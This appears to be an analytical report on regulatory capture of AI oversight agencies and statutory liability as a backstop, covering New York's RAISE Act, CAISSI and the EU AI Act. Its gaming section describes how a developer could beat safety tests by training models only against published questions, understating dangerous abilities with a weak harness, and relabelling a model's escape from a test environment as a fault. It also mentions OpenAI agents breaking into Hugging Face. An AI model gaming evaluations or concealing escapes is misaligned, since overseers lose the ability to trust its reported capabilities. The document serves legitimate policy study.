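# Regulatory capture of AI oversight agencies and statutory liability as a backstop

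## How AI companies are overseen and who can enforce the law against them

Frontier AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the largest general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to set up bodies to oversee them. A long-standing worry about regulators is regulatory capture, where an industry's influence on those who make or enforce its rules leads to policy against the public interest. Another worry is gaming, where a company satisfies the letter or the measurement of a rule without reducing the risk behind it. One proposed answer is statutory liability, where a law requires developers to pay when they break certain duties and lets people outside the agency sue to collect. The lawsuits would serve as a backstop, a way to enforce the law when the agency has failed to. Most of the relevant law is American, because the proposal relies on state legislatures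 and private litigation.

### One violation, three enforcers

Suppose a state statute requires developers to test each new model before release for its ability to help an attacker break into computers. An invented company, Corvid, skips the test to meet a launch date. Four months later, a criminal uses Corvid's model to write a worm that locks up computers at a chain of clinics and exposes patient records.

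A regulatory agency might have stopped this early. Its staff write the detailed rules under the statute (which tests count, who may run them, what the developer must file) and can ask for Corvid's test report before launch. If Corvid doesn't provide it, the agency can order the company to hold the release or, after a hearing, fine it, and Corvid can challenge the decision in court. But the agency has to be willing to act. If its head lets Corvid off with a warning, outsiders can usually do little. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law.

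The state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and, in most states, an elected politician. Lawyers in that office investigate, and can subpoena Corvid's internal emails, then file a case and ask a judge to impose the penalty in the statute. They don't write testing rules. They have to prove that Corvid skipped the test but not that anyone was hurt, so they could sue before the worm appears if they learn of the lapse. The penalty money goes to the state. But the office also has to staff consumer fraud and antitrust cases, and it can settle or drop the Corvid case for reasons largely unrelated to Corvid.

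The clinics and their patients can sue as well, though what they must prove depends on the statute. If it contains a private right of action, a provision that lets private persons sue over a violation, they can sue over the skipped test. The patients could bring a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and the lawyers typically take a share of any money recovered. Officials don't have to approve the suit and can't call it off. Without such a provision, the clinics must rely on ordinary negligence law and show that Corvid's carelessness caused their loss, which is harder because a criminal, not Corvid, released the worm.

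### Kinds of liability, and what Congress can do to them

Lawyers call control before harm occurs *ex ante* (rules, inspections, licences) and control after it occurs *ex post* (investigations, lawsuits). A penalty for skipping a required test has features of both, since it punishes a past breach but may come before any harm. Ex ante control has a clear advantage where the harm could be enormous. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a court cannot collect more from a company than the company has, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Ex post enforcement has the advantage of better information, because a judge and jury examine an accident that has happened, whereas a regulator has to foresee it, often while knowing much less about the technology than the company does.

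The ordinary law of accidents is tort law, which judges have mostly built up case by case. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care by precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, and often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took all due care. Courts apply strict liability to only a few kinds of cases, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and hesitate to add new ones.

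When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, courts had largely not decided how either standard applies to a general-purpose AI model. They found little if any case law, and thought that courts in different states could disagree over whether a developer is liable for a stranger's misuse of its model, which is the problem the clinics face. Tort claims can also take years to reach a final judgment, and the vast majority of viable ones settle first, so judges get few chances to resolve the question.

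Statutory liability, which a legislature creates by passing a law, can avoid much of that wait. Legislators can make skipping a test a violation in itself, specify who may sue, and set civil penalties or statutory damages in advance. A civil penalty is a sum fixed or capped by the statute, usually sought by a public enforcer and kept by the state. Statutory damages are a fixed sum that a private plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss.

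Civil penalties and statutory damages can produce very different totals from the same facts. Suppose Corvid's statute caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation and sets statutory damages at $1,000 for each person whose records leaked. An attorney general who proves one skipped test collects at most $1 million, while a class of 40,000 patients collects $40 million without having to prove how much they lost.

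Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law of either kind, including lawsuits brought under it. Congress can preempt state law outright by forbidding states to regulate a subject, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. A federal act that barred states from regulating model testing would end the attorney general's case against Corvid and, depending on its wording, might also end the patients' class action and the clinics' negligence suit. Members of Congress have already tried to preempt state AI laws, and state legislatures have kept passing them.

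### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

The US federal government has no regulator for frontier AI, but it does have a testing body, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) earlier in 2026, and its new name matches the vocabulary of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026.

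CAISSI can only advise. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for capabilities that may threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons) and helps industry write voluntary standards. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as signatories in May. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a system adds to what a person could do without it. None of the functions NIST lists for the centre would let it demand a model, block a release or fine anyone. Corvid would have broken no law if it had turned down a CAISSI evaluation. The list also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments",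 which is an unusual task for a body that tests safety.

White House officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Duball also noted that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors did not include the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices.

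On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out the administration's accord with the six developers, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, Daws wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

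Binding American law on frontier AI comes from the states. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), though most of these concern other issues, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

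New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, treats each of Corvid's three possible opponents differently. The act covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act prescribes no particular test, but Corvid, if it were large enough, would break the law by skipping a test it had promised in its own framework.

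The agency is an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. It can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It also collects incident reports and bills the large developers for its running costs. After notice and a hearing, it can directly penalise a developer for failing to register, filing false information or not paying its share of those costs. The office got its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

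For more serious violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, the New York attorney general must go to court to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Its staff will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

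The act expressly creates no private right of action. It also exempts the incident reports from the state's public-records law, so the clinics could not learn of an earlier near miss by requesting the office's files. It leaves existing remedies in place, so the clinics could still sue Corvid for negligence.

People are already bringing private suits under other laws. A class action in San Francisco concerns the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs' lawyers rely on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. This anti-hacking statute is much older than any frontier AI law, and it lets victims sue.

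Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, this power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The Act gives private persons no right to sue for damages, so only officials could enforce it against a European Corvid.

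### The argument for a backstop

Van der Merwe and colleagues give a cautious version of the case for liability as a check on capture. Many courts in many states, they argue, may be a less vulnerable target for lobbying than one central agency. They add that rich companies may manage to influence many courts too, and that industry groups have long had a hand in rewriting tort law. Forced to choose between regulation and tort, they would probably take regulation. The proposal for a statutory backstop keeps the regulator and adds the lawsuits, and it rests on more than the point about courts. Set out in full, it has seven premises:

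1. Agencies that oversee AI companies are prone to capture.
2. Companies can game the agencies' rules.
3. An enforcer separate from the agency is harder to capture.
4. Private rights of action supply such an enforcer.
5. The penalties are large enough to change what companies do.
6. Liability still works when the agency has failed.
7. Copies of the statute in several states make it harder to disable.

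If all seven premises are true, legislatures have good reason to make AI developers liable by statute, let private parties enforce the statute, and pass nearly the same text in many states. The next seven sections test the premises one at a time, in this order.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Either capture or gaming would be reason enough to want a backstop, since companies may satisfy a rule only on paper even when the agency enforcing it has not been captured. The premises about penalties and agency failure are harder to do without. Even a plaintiff beyond the influence of lobbyists achieves little if the sum at stake is trivial, or if the court dismisses the case because the captured agency had certified the model as safe. Enforcement by an attorney general, who is also outside the agency, can partly substitute for private suits, and legislators in California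 and New York have so far settled for that.

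## What regulatory capture is and how far it reaches AI oversight

The argument for statutory liability as a backstop assumes that agencies overseeing AI companies are prone to capture. People often use "capture" for any official decision that pleases a company, which makes the assumption nearly impossible to check. Economists and political scientists mean something narrower, although their meaning has shifted over the past fifty years.

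### From protected incumbents to weak rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Protection from rivals is one of the things established companies most want from a government. They can get it through licences that officials refuse to newcomers, or through a requirement that large companies already meet and small ones can't afford.

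Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, persuades an agency to require every company that trains a large model to have a testing department of at least fifty people. Corvid already has one. A start-up with thirty employees drops out of the market, and Corvid raises its prices by $5 a year for each of its 20 million customers. The extra $100 million a year pays for many lobbyists to defend the rule, while no customer will give up a day's work to fight over $5. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same imbalance with AI and thinks companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules legislators write to constrain them.

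Later scholars widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguished a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, counted both rules that an industry has weakened and strict rules that keep out its rivals. Carpenter called the weakening kind "corrosive capture". Carpenter and Moss also required intent and repetition, so a single bad decision made under a lobbyist's influence wouldn't qualify.

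*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) condenses this literature into a two-part test. Capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and industry actors must have brought it about by influencing policymakers. The outcome may be a weak rule, no rule at all, lax enforcement, or an agency that legislators have left without the money to enforce anything. It is not capture if Corvid lobbies against a testing rule and loses, if Corvid wins and the public is better off, or if officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

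Stigler's version of capture, in which big developers use rules to shut out rivals, may call for fewer rules, while the corrosive version, in which they keep rules weak, may call for more enforcers. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI have had Stigler's version in mind. But a majority of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried that regulation would be too weak or wouldn't exist, and only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The backstop argument depends on those experts being right, because a private lawsuit can do something about a rule that nobody enforces, but not much about a licence that only Corvid can get.

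### What doesn't count as capture

Suppose an agency drops a hacking test from its required tests a month after Corvid's engineers visit. That looks bad, but it has several possible explanations other than capture.

The engineers may have been right that the test only measured whether a model could recite published exploits, which anyone can find with a search engine. Regulators often need companies' technical knowledge, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. It would help to know whether the agency also heard from people who disagreed with Corvid, and whether evidence other than Corvid's word supports the agency's reasons.

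An agency may also have nobody who can read the test results. *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025) notes that California's privacy agency missed deadlines for writing its rules and then delayed enforcing some of them. It also quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who doubted that governments in budget trouble would fund AI regulation over public services.

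Even without lobbying, a staff shortage can produce the result Stigler predicted. Frazier argues that an attorney general with too few lawyers may go after the smallest labs first, because they have weaker compliance departments and legal teams. The big labs would then face less competition. Frazier was writing in June 2025 about an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. The prediction fits the final text less well, because the heavier duties now fall only on developers above a revenue threshold. But an attorney general could still go after a company just above that threshold before one the size of OpenAI. This is capture only if the industry caused the shortage, for example by lobbying legislators to cut the enforcement budget.

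Elected officials may also have changed the policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the Trump administration's decision to halt or drop hundreds of enforcement cases over alleged corporate wrongdoing as an example of government complicity. A president who campaigns on deregulation and then deregulates is doing what he told voters he would do, even if the policy is bad. But Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, contributed $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, which makes it hard to separate the voters' choice from a company owner's influence.

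Or the head of the agency may simply agree with Corvid. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, embraced by many policymakers since 2022, that dismantling safety oversight makes a country more secure because its companies can then dominate AI. Abiri thinks this is badly wrong, but an official can believe it honestly. AI companies regularly make the same argument to legislators, so even an honest belief may have come from lobbyists. Emails or speeches from before the lobbying began would help show whether the official already held it.

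### How influence reaches AI policy

Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), argues that capture is especially likely in AI. Dickinson expects the same because the large technology companies are well organised, and cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant on agencies that lack the expertise and resources to regulate a new technology and so turn to the industry's own experts for guidance. These arguments are based on the structure of the industry, and finding out what companies actually do requires asking people who observe them.

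Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a table of possible mechanisms of capture, could add their own, and said which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, companies' management of information in 9, the status of industry figures in 7, and the media in 7.

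People who study corporate influence professionally may overestimate it, and the table may have suggested some of their answers. But interviews can reveal things that leave no public record, such as dinner invitations. Most of the interviewees, despite their worries, did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though very little such policy existed then.

**Lobbying and money.** The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry organisations hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that year that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One interviewee reported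 that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues describe how Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have since put tens of millions of dollars behind industry-friendly policies through super PACs, which are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums.

**Dependence on company information.** Corvid runs its own tests, keeps the logs and knows which results it left out. An official who wants to know whether Corvid's model can help write a computer worm has to ask Corvid. Without lying, the company can answer slowly or answer a slightly different question, and the official then writes a rule around the risks Corvid chose to describe. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange,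 mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

State testing bodies can narrow this gap for the government without narrowing it for anyone else. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) points out that the UK AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its evaluation results or whether companies have acted on them. The institute cites security and intellectual property as its reasons.

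**The revolving door.** Most people qualified to regulate a frontier lab are people a frontier lab would hire. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives for AI regulators, warns that this can lead to group-think about the risks. An official who hopes to work at Corvid in two years also has a reason not to annoy it now. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI start-up Mistral as a shareholder and adviser and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

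Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, though several expected it to grow once companies had rules to interpret. Companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress. One interviewee thought that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to favor the most extreme forms of regulation, which could be due to capture or to a better understanding of the technology.

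**Agenda-setting.** Companies can influence which questions officials ask before anyone drafts a rule. They may, for instance, present the danger as a matter for businesses that use a model and not for the one that built it. Yew and Judge trace a more elaborate version through the testing of AI models:

1. Companies publish safety frameworks that promise stricter precautions once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability.
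2. They present the tests as rigorous enough to decide when those precautions begin.
3. When legislators propose binding rules, companies describe the science of testing as too young to support them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point about California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, and OpenAI had asked the US government in 2023 to concentrate on helping the science mature.
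4. Academics and government institutes, some of them with company money, do more research on testing. This makes the voluntary frameworks more respectable, and the binding rules wait.

Yew and Judge call this "anti-regulatory AI" and also apply the term to open-source releases and alignment techniques. They don't argue that the tests are useless. A test can be both worth running and politically convenient, and the science of testing was indeed new in 2024.

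New York's RAISE Act is binding, but it holds large developers to risk frameworks they write themselves, so it stays close to what they had already chosen to do. A former congressional staffer had anticipated this kind of law, telling Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices because that saves them new compliance costs and forces competitors up to the same level. The resemblance doesn't prove capture, since a legislator with no industry contacts might also have started from the existing frameworks. A binding promise is also better than a voluntary one. How far companies can satisfy such a law on paper is a separate question about gaming, which arises even if nobody lobbied for the law.

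**Cultural capture.** Officials may lean towards people they admire, know socially or regard as their own kind. The legal scholar James Kwak described this among bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. Of these influences, Wei and colleagues' interviewees spoke most about status in AI. They said that elected officials like to be near a "cool tech CEO", and that some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as outdated and claim that the people who build AI systems aren't afraid of them. None of the interviewees suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. Many thought that no targeted remedy would work, since disclosure rules can't cover admiration.

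A company can fund the laboratories of scholars who already agree with it, or put them on an advisory board, without having to change anyone's mind. Many academics also can't study large models without companies' computing power. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped to fund independent research on safety evaluation, and Meta has given grants to university staff for new benchmarks. The resulting research may be excellent, but fewer people may work on questions that no company wants to fund.

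Standards committees give companies a more direct route to influence, because regulators often adopt the standards the committees write. Large companies can afford to send people to every meeting, and consumer groups usually can't. Companies would not need to influence an outside committee under the federal plan, which would let industry leaders set up their own organisation for AI safety standards.

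### Counting influence in news reports and public comments

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure the range of influence from press reports. They looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture, in five categories, in 100 news articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a set that researchers had collected on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two readers labelled each article. The team found 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters reports, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

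The count of 249 can include conduct that isn't regulatory capture, because the list of patterns covers exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining about unfair treatment and disregarding existing laws. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, hasn't captured a regulator by doing so. The articles were also difficult to label. On their first pass, the two readers chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters.

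Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't show whether any of these patterns caused a regulatory outcome. Coding news coverage can show what kinds of influence journalists report and which arguments companies make in public, but it will miss influence that journalists never learned about, which may well be the most effective kind.

Public comments leave a more complete record. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. One theory of capture holds that well-funded companies win by giving officials so much technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI, from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments,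 leaving out very short ones and copies from mass campaigns. Then they used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

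The word "alone" matters in that conclusion. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so some of the industry's evidence may come through them. Citation counts also don't show what persuaded officials, and many of the 40 proposals never led to a rule whose text could be compared with the comments. Even an official reply is weak evidence of influence. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues discuss, Love found that the binding text didn't change in roughly two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a comment. Companies that can get private meetings also have less need to submit comments with detailed citations.

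In a chapter on detecting and measuring capture in the 2013 book, Carpenter asked for much more evidence than any of these methods can supply. An investigator has to define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The investigator then has to show that the industry worked for that shift and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it, not just that a rule matches what companies wanted.

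### Three cases

**The delay to the AI Act.** The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Many of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). People who lose a job or a loan to a faulty system have less protection in the meantime, so there is a reasonable case that the delay is against the public interest. When the European Commission proposed a delay, it argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies couldn't comply with duties nobody had yet spelled out.

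Birhane and colleagues argue that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully come into effect. That shows that the Commission and the industry agreed, but it doesn't show that the Commission would have kept to the original dates without the lobbying, particularly if the standards really were late.

But companies help to write those standards. An employee of a European think tank suggested to Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that some companies could be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. If so, the Commission's best excuse would itself be a product of industry influence. The committees' minutes and successive drafts would help greatly to settle this, as would the Commission's internal estimates, from before and after its meetings with companies, of how long a delay it needed. If the drafts were late because the subject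 is hard, and officials had chosen similar dates before the lobbying, the case for capture would be weak.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. On 11 February 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, found the decision troubling because it came right after US Vice President JD Vance attacked regulation at the Paris AI summit, and asked whether the Commission was following an American agenda.

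If pressure from Washington led to the directive's withdrawal, that was capture by the AI industry only if companies had asked for the pressure. If the EU's member governments already opposed the directive for their own reasons, its withdrawal was ordinary politics. Records of those governments' positions before February 2025, and drafts of the Commission's work programme from before the summit, would distinguish these explanations. Letters from companies to US or EU officials would be stronger evidence than the timing of a speech. Whatever the cause, the withdrawn law was a liability law, and legislators who want liability as a backstop have to get it past the same lobbyists.

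In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI, signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first US agreements of this kind. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* interprets them as a sign that industry had convinced the government to regulate AI in lockstep with it. The paper adds that large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047, which would have placed fairly narrow requirements on the largest companies.

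This is the closest of the three to the capture of an agency, but also the weakest. The institute had no power to demand a model, so without the agreements it would probably have had less access, and the public would have been worse off. If the industry captured anything, it was the decision to leave the institute without powers, and evidence of that should be sought in Congress. Whether the agency itself was captured would depend on what the agreements allowed. A clause that let a company block unwelcome findings would be strong evidence of capture, as would drafts of an evaluation that became milder after the company read them. If the staff published their findings over a company's objections, that would count heavily against capture.

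On the public evidence, none of these cases passes the whole test. But the premise of the backstop argument is only that agencies are prone to capture. The access, the money and the dependence on company information are well documented, and together they are a good reason to plan for capture, though not to conclude that it has already happened.

### Objections

The hardest part of the test is the public interest, because people disagree about what it is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, and a rule that serves one goal may damage another. Someone who thinks strict testing would cause deaths by delaying new medicines will see a weak testing rule as a success. One way around this disagreement is to judge an agency by the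 purpose that legislators wrote into its statute. If the law says that developers must manage catastrophic risk, and the agency stops checking whether they do, critics can object without a complete theory of the public interest, though this approach doesn't help when the industry shaped the statute.

Companies also make the accusation themselves. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on LessWrong, describes industry interests that cry "regulatory capture" to stop regulation, and argues that the people most suspicious of corporate power are also the most likely to believe them. Wei and colleagues likewise question the sincerity of some corporate warnings, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. An investor in small AI companies has an obvious interest in saying that safety rules would entrench the big ones, but the claim could still be true. It would be better to judge each proposed rule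 by who could afford to comply with it than by who objects to it.

Dickinson makes the more principled version of this argument. If incumbents capture new technology laws, legislators should mostly stop writing them and rely on general law, including ordinary tort suits. The backstop proposal is based on the same view of capture and also relies on courts, but it would have legislators write new duties for the courts to enforce. Its supporters therefore have to explain why companies that can shape an agency's rules couldn't shape those duties too.

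Groups other than AI companies might also want to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, health care, education and media companies among the groups whose income AI may threaten. They could push an agency to be too strict, which would fail the public without serving the companies it regulates. Private lawsuits would not fix this, and lawyers who make their living from them would have interests of their own.

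The November 2026 midterm elections are the most recent evidence that the AI industry's money can't reliably buy policy. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Transformer also found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry groups' losses may be due more to the national swing to the Democrats than to voters turning against AI money.

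The defeat is much weaker evidence about agencies than about elections, where opponents can organise and anyone can see who paid for an advertisement. Few voters will follow how New York's AI office decides what an incident report must contain, but the companies that must file those reports will follow it closely.

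## Gaming, or meeting a rule without reducing the risk

The second premise of the backstop argument is that companies can game an agency's rules. This can happen without capture, that is, without officials giving way to the industry. An honest and well-staffed agency can still approve a dangerous model because its staff check a test score or a document, and the company has a good deal of control over both. A captured agency can have the opposite problem, where an official receives accurate reports and ignores them.

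Suppose again that the law requires Corvid to test its model's hacking ability before release. The launch could go in four ways:

| | Corvid doesn't game the test | Corvid games the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency not captured** | Corvid reports that the model can write a working worm. The agency holds the release. | Corvid has trained the model to refuse the questions on the published test and little else. A careful examiner sees a pass and approves the model. |
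| **Agency captured** | Corvid reports the worm accurately. The agency head, whom Corvid has lobbied for a year, lets the release go ahead. | Corvid persuades the agency to adopt a test its model already passes. Nobody at the agency checks whether the test measures anything. |

A new agency head might act on an accurate report that the old one ignored, but would need a better test to catch a model that has learned the answers. A second enforcer would need one too. If the statute only requires Corvid to pass the published test, the clinics would lose their suit if Corvid passed it.

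### How an AI developer could do it

Laws on frontier AI usually apply above some threshold, such as the 10^26 training operations in New York's RAISE Act. Legislators like thresholds because nobody can measure danger directly and companies want to know whether the law covers them. But Corvid could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and make up the difference by letting the model reason for longer when it answers. Staying below the threshold isn't gaming if the model really is less dangerous. Corvid could also avoid a revenue threshold by dividing its business among subsidiaries, unless the law counts the whole corporate group. Firms do respond to thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) found that French firms clustered just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin to apply.

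A company that knows a fixed test in advance has an incentive to train its model for that test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. No law was involved, but a safety test with published questions would have the same weakness.

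A company wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it can game the test by making little effort to draw those abilities out. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that the software around a model (the "harness" that lets it use tools and take actions) can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Corvid could test its model with a poor harness and report the result truthfully.

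When a law holds a company to its own safety framework, the company writes the standard by which others will judge it. Corvid can promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" when it "determines" that a risk is "material", and it will be very hard to show that it broke that promise. The law also penalises candour, because a rival that promises a particular test on a particular date, with a particular score that would stop the launch, gives its future opponents in court specific commitments to use against it.

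A company that picks and pays its assessor can choose a lenient one, which gives assessors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than smokestacks, so repeat measurements might catch less, but random assignment and central payment don't depend on the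 technology.

Incident reporting depends on the company to classify its own accidents. Corvid might log a model's escape from a test environment as a software fault. If the reporting deadline runs from when the company concludes that an incident has occurred, Corvid might also take three weeks to reach that conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a voluntary scheme for publishing cases where its models misbehave, along with six such reports. A company that volunteers reports deserves some credit, but it also decides which cases qualify.

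### Volkswagen and Boeing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described a pure case of gaming in its notice of violation to Volkswagen in September 2015. Software in about 482,000 diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect whether the car was on a test bench. The software ran the full emissions controls during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

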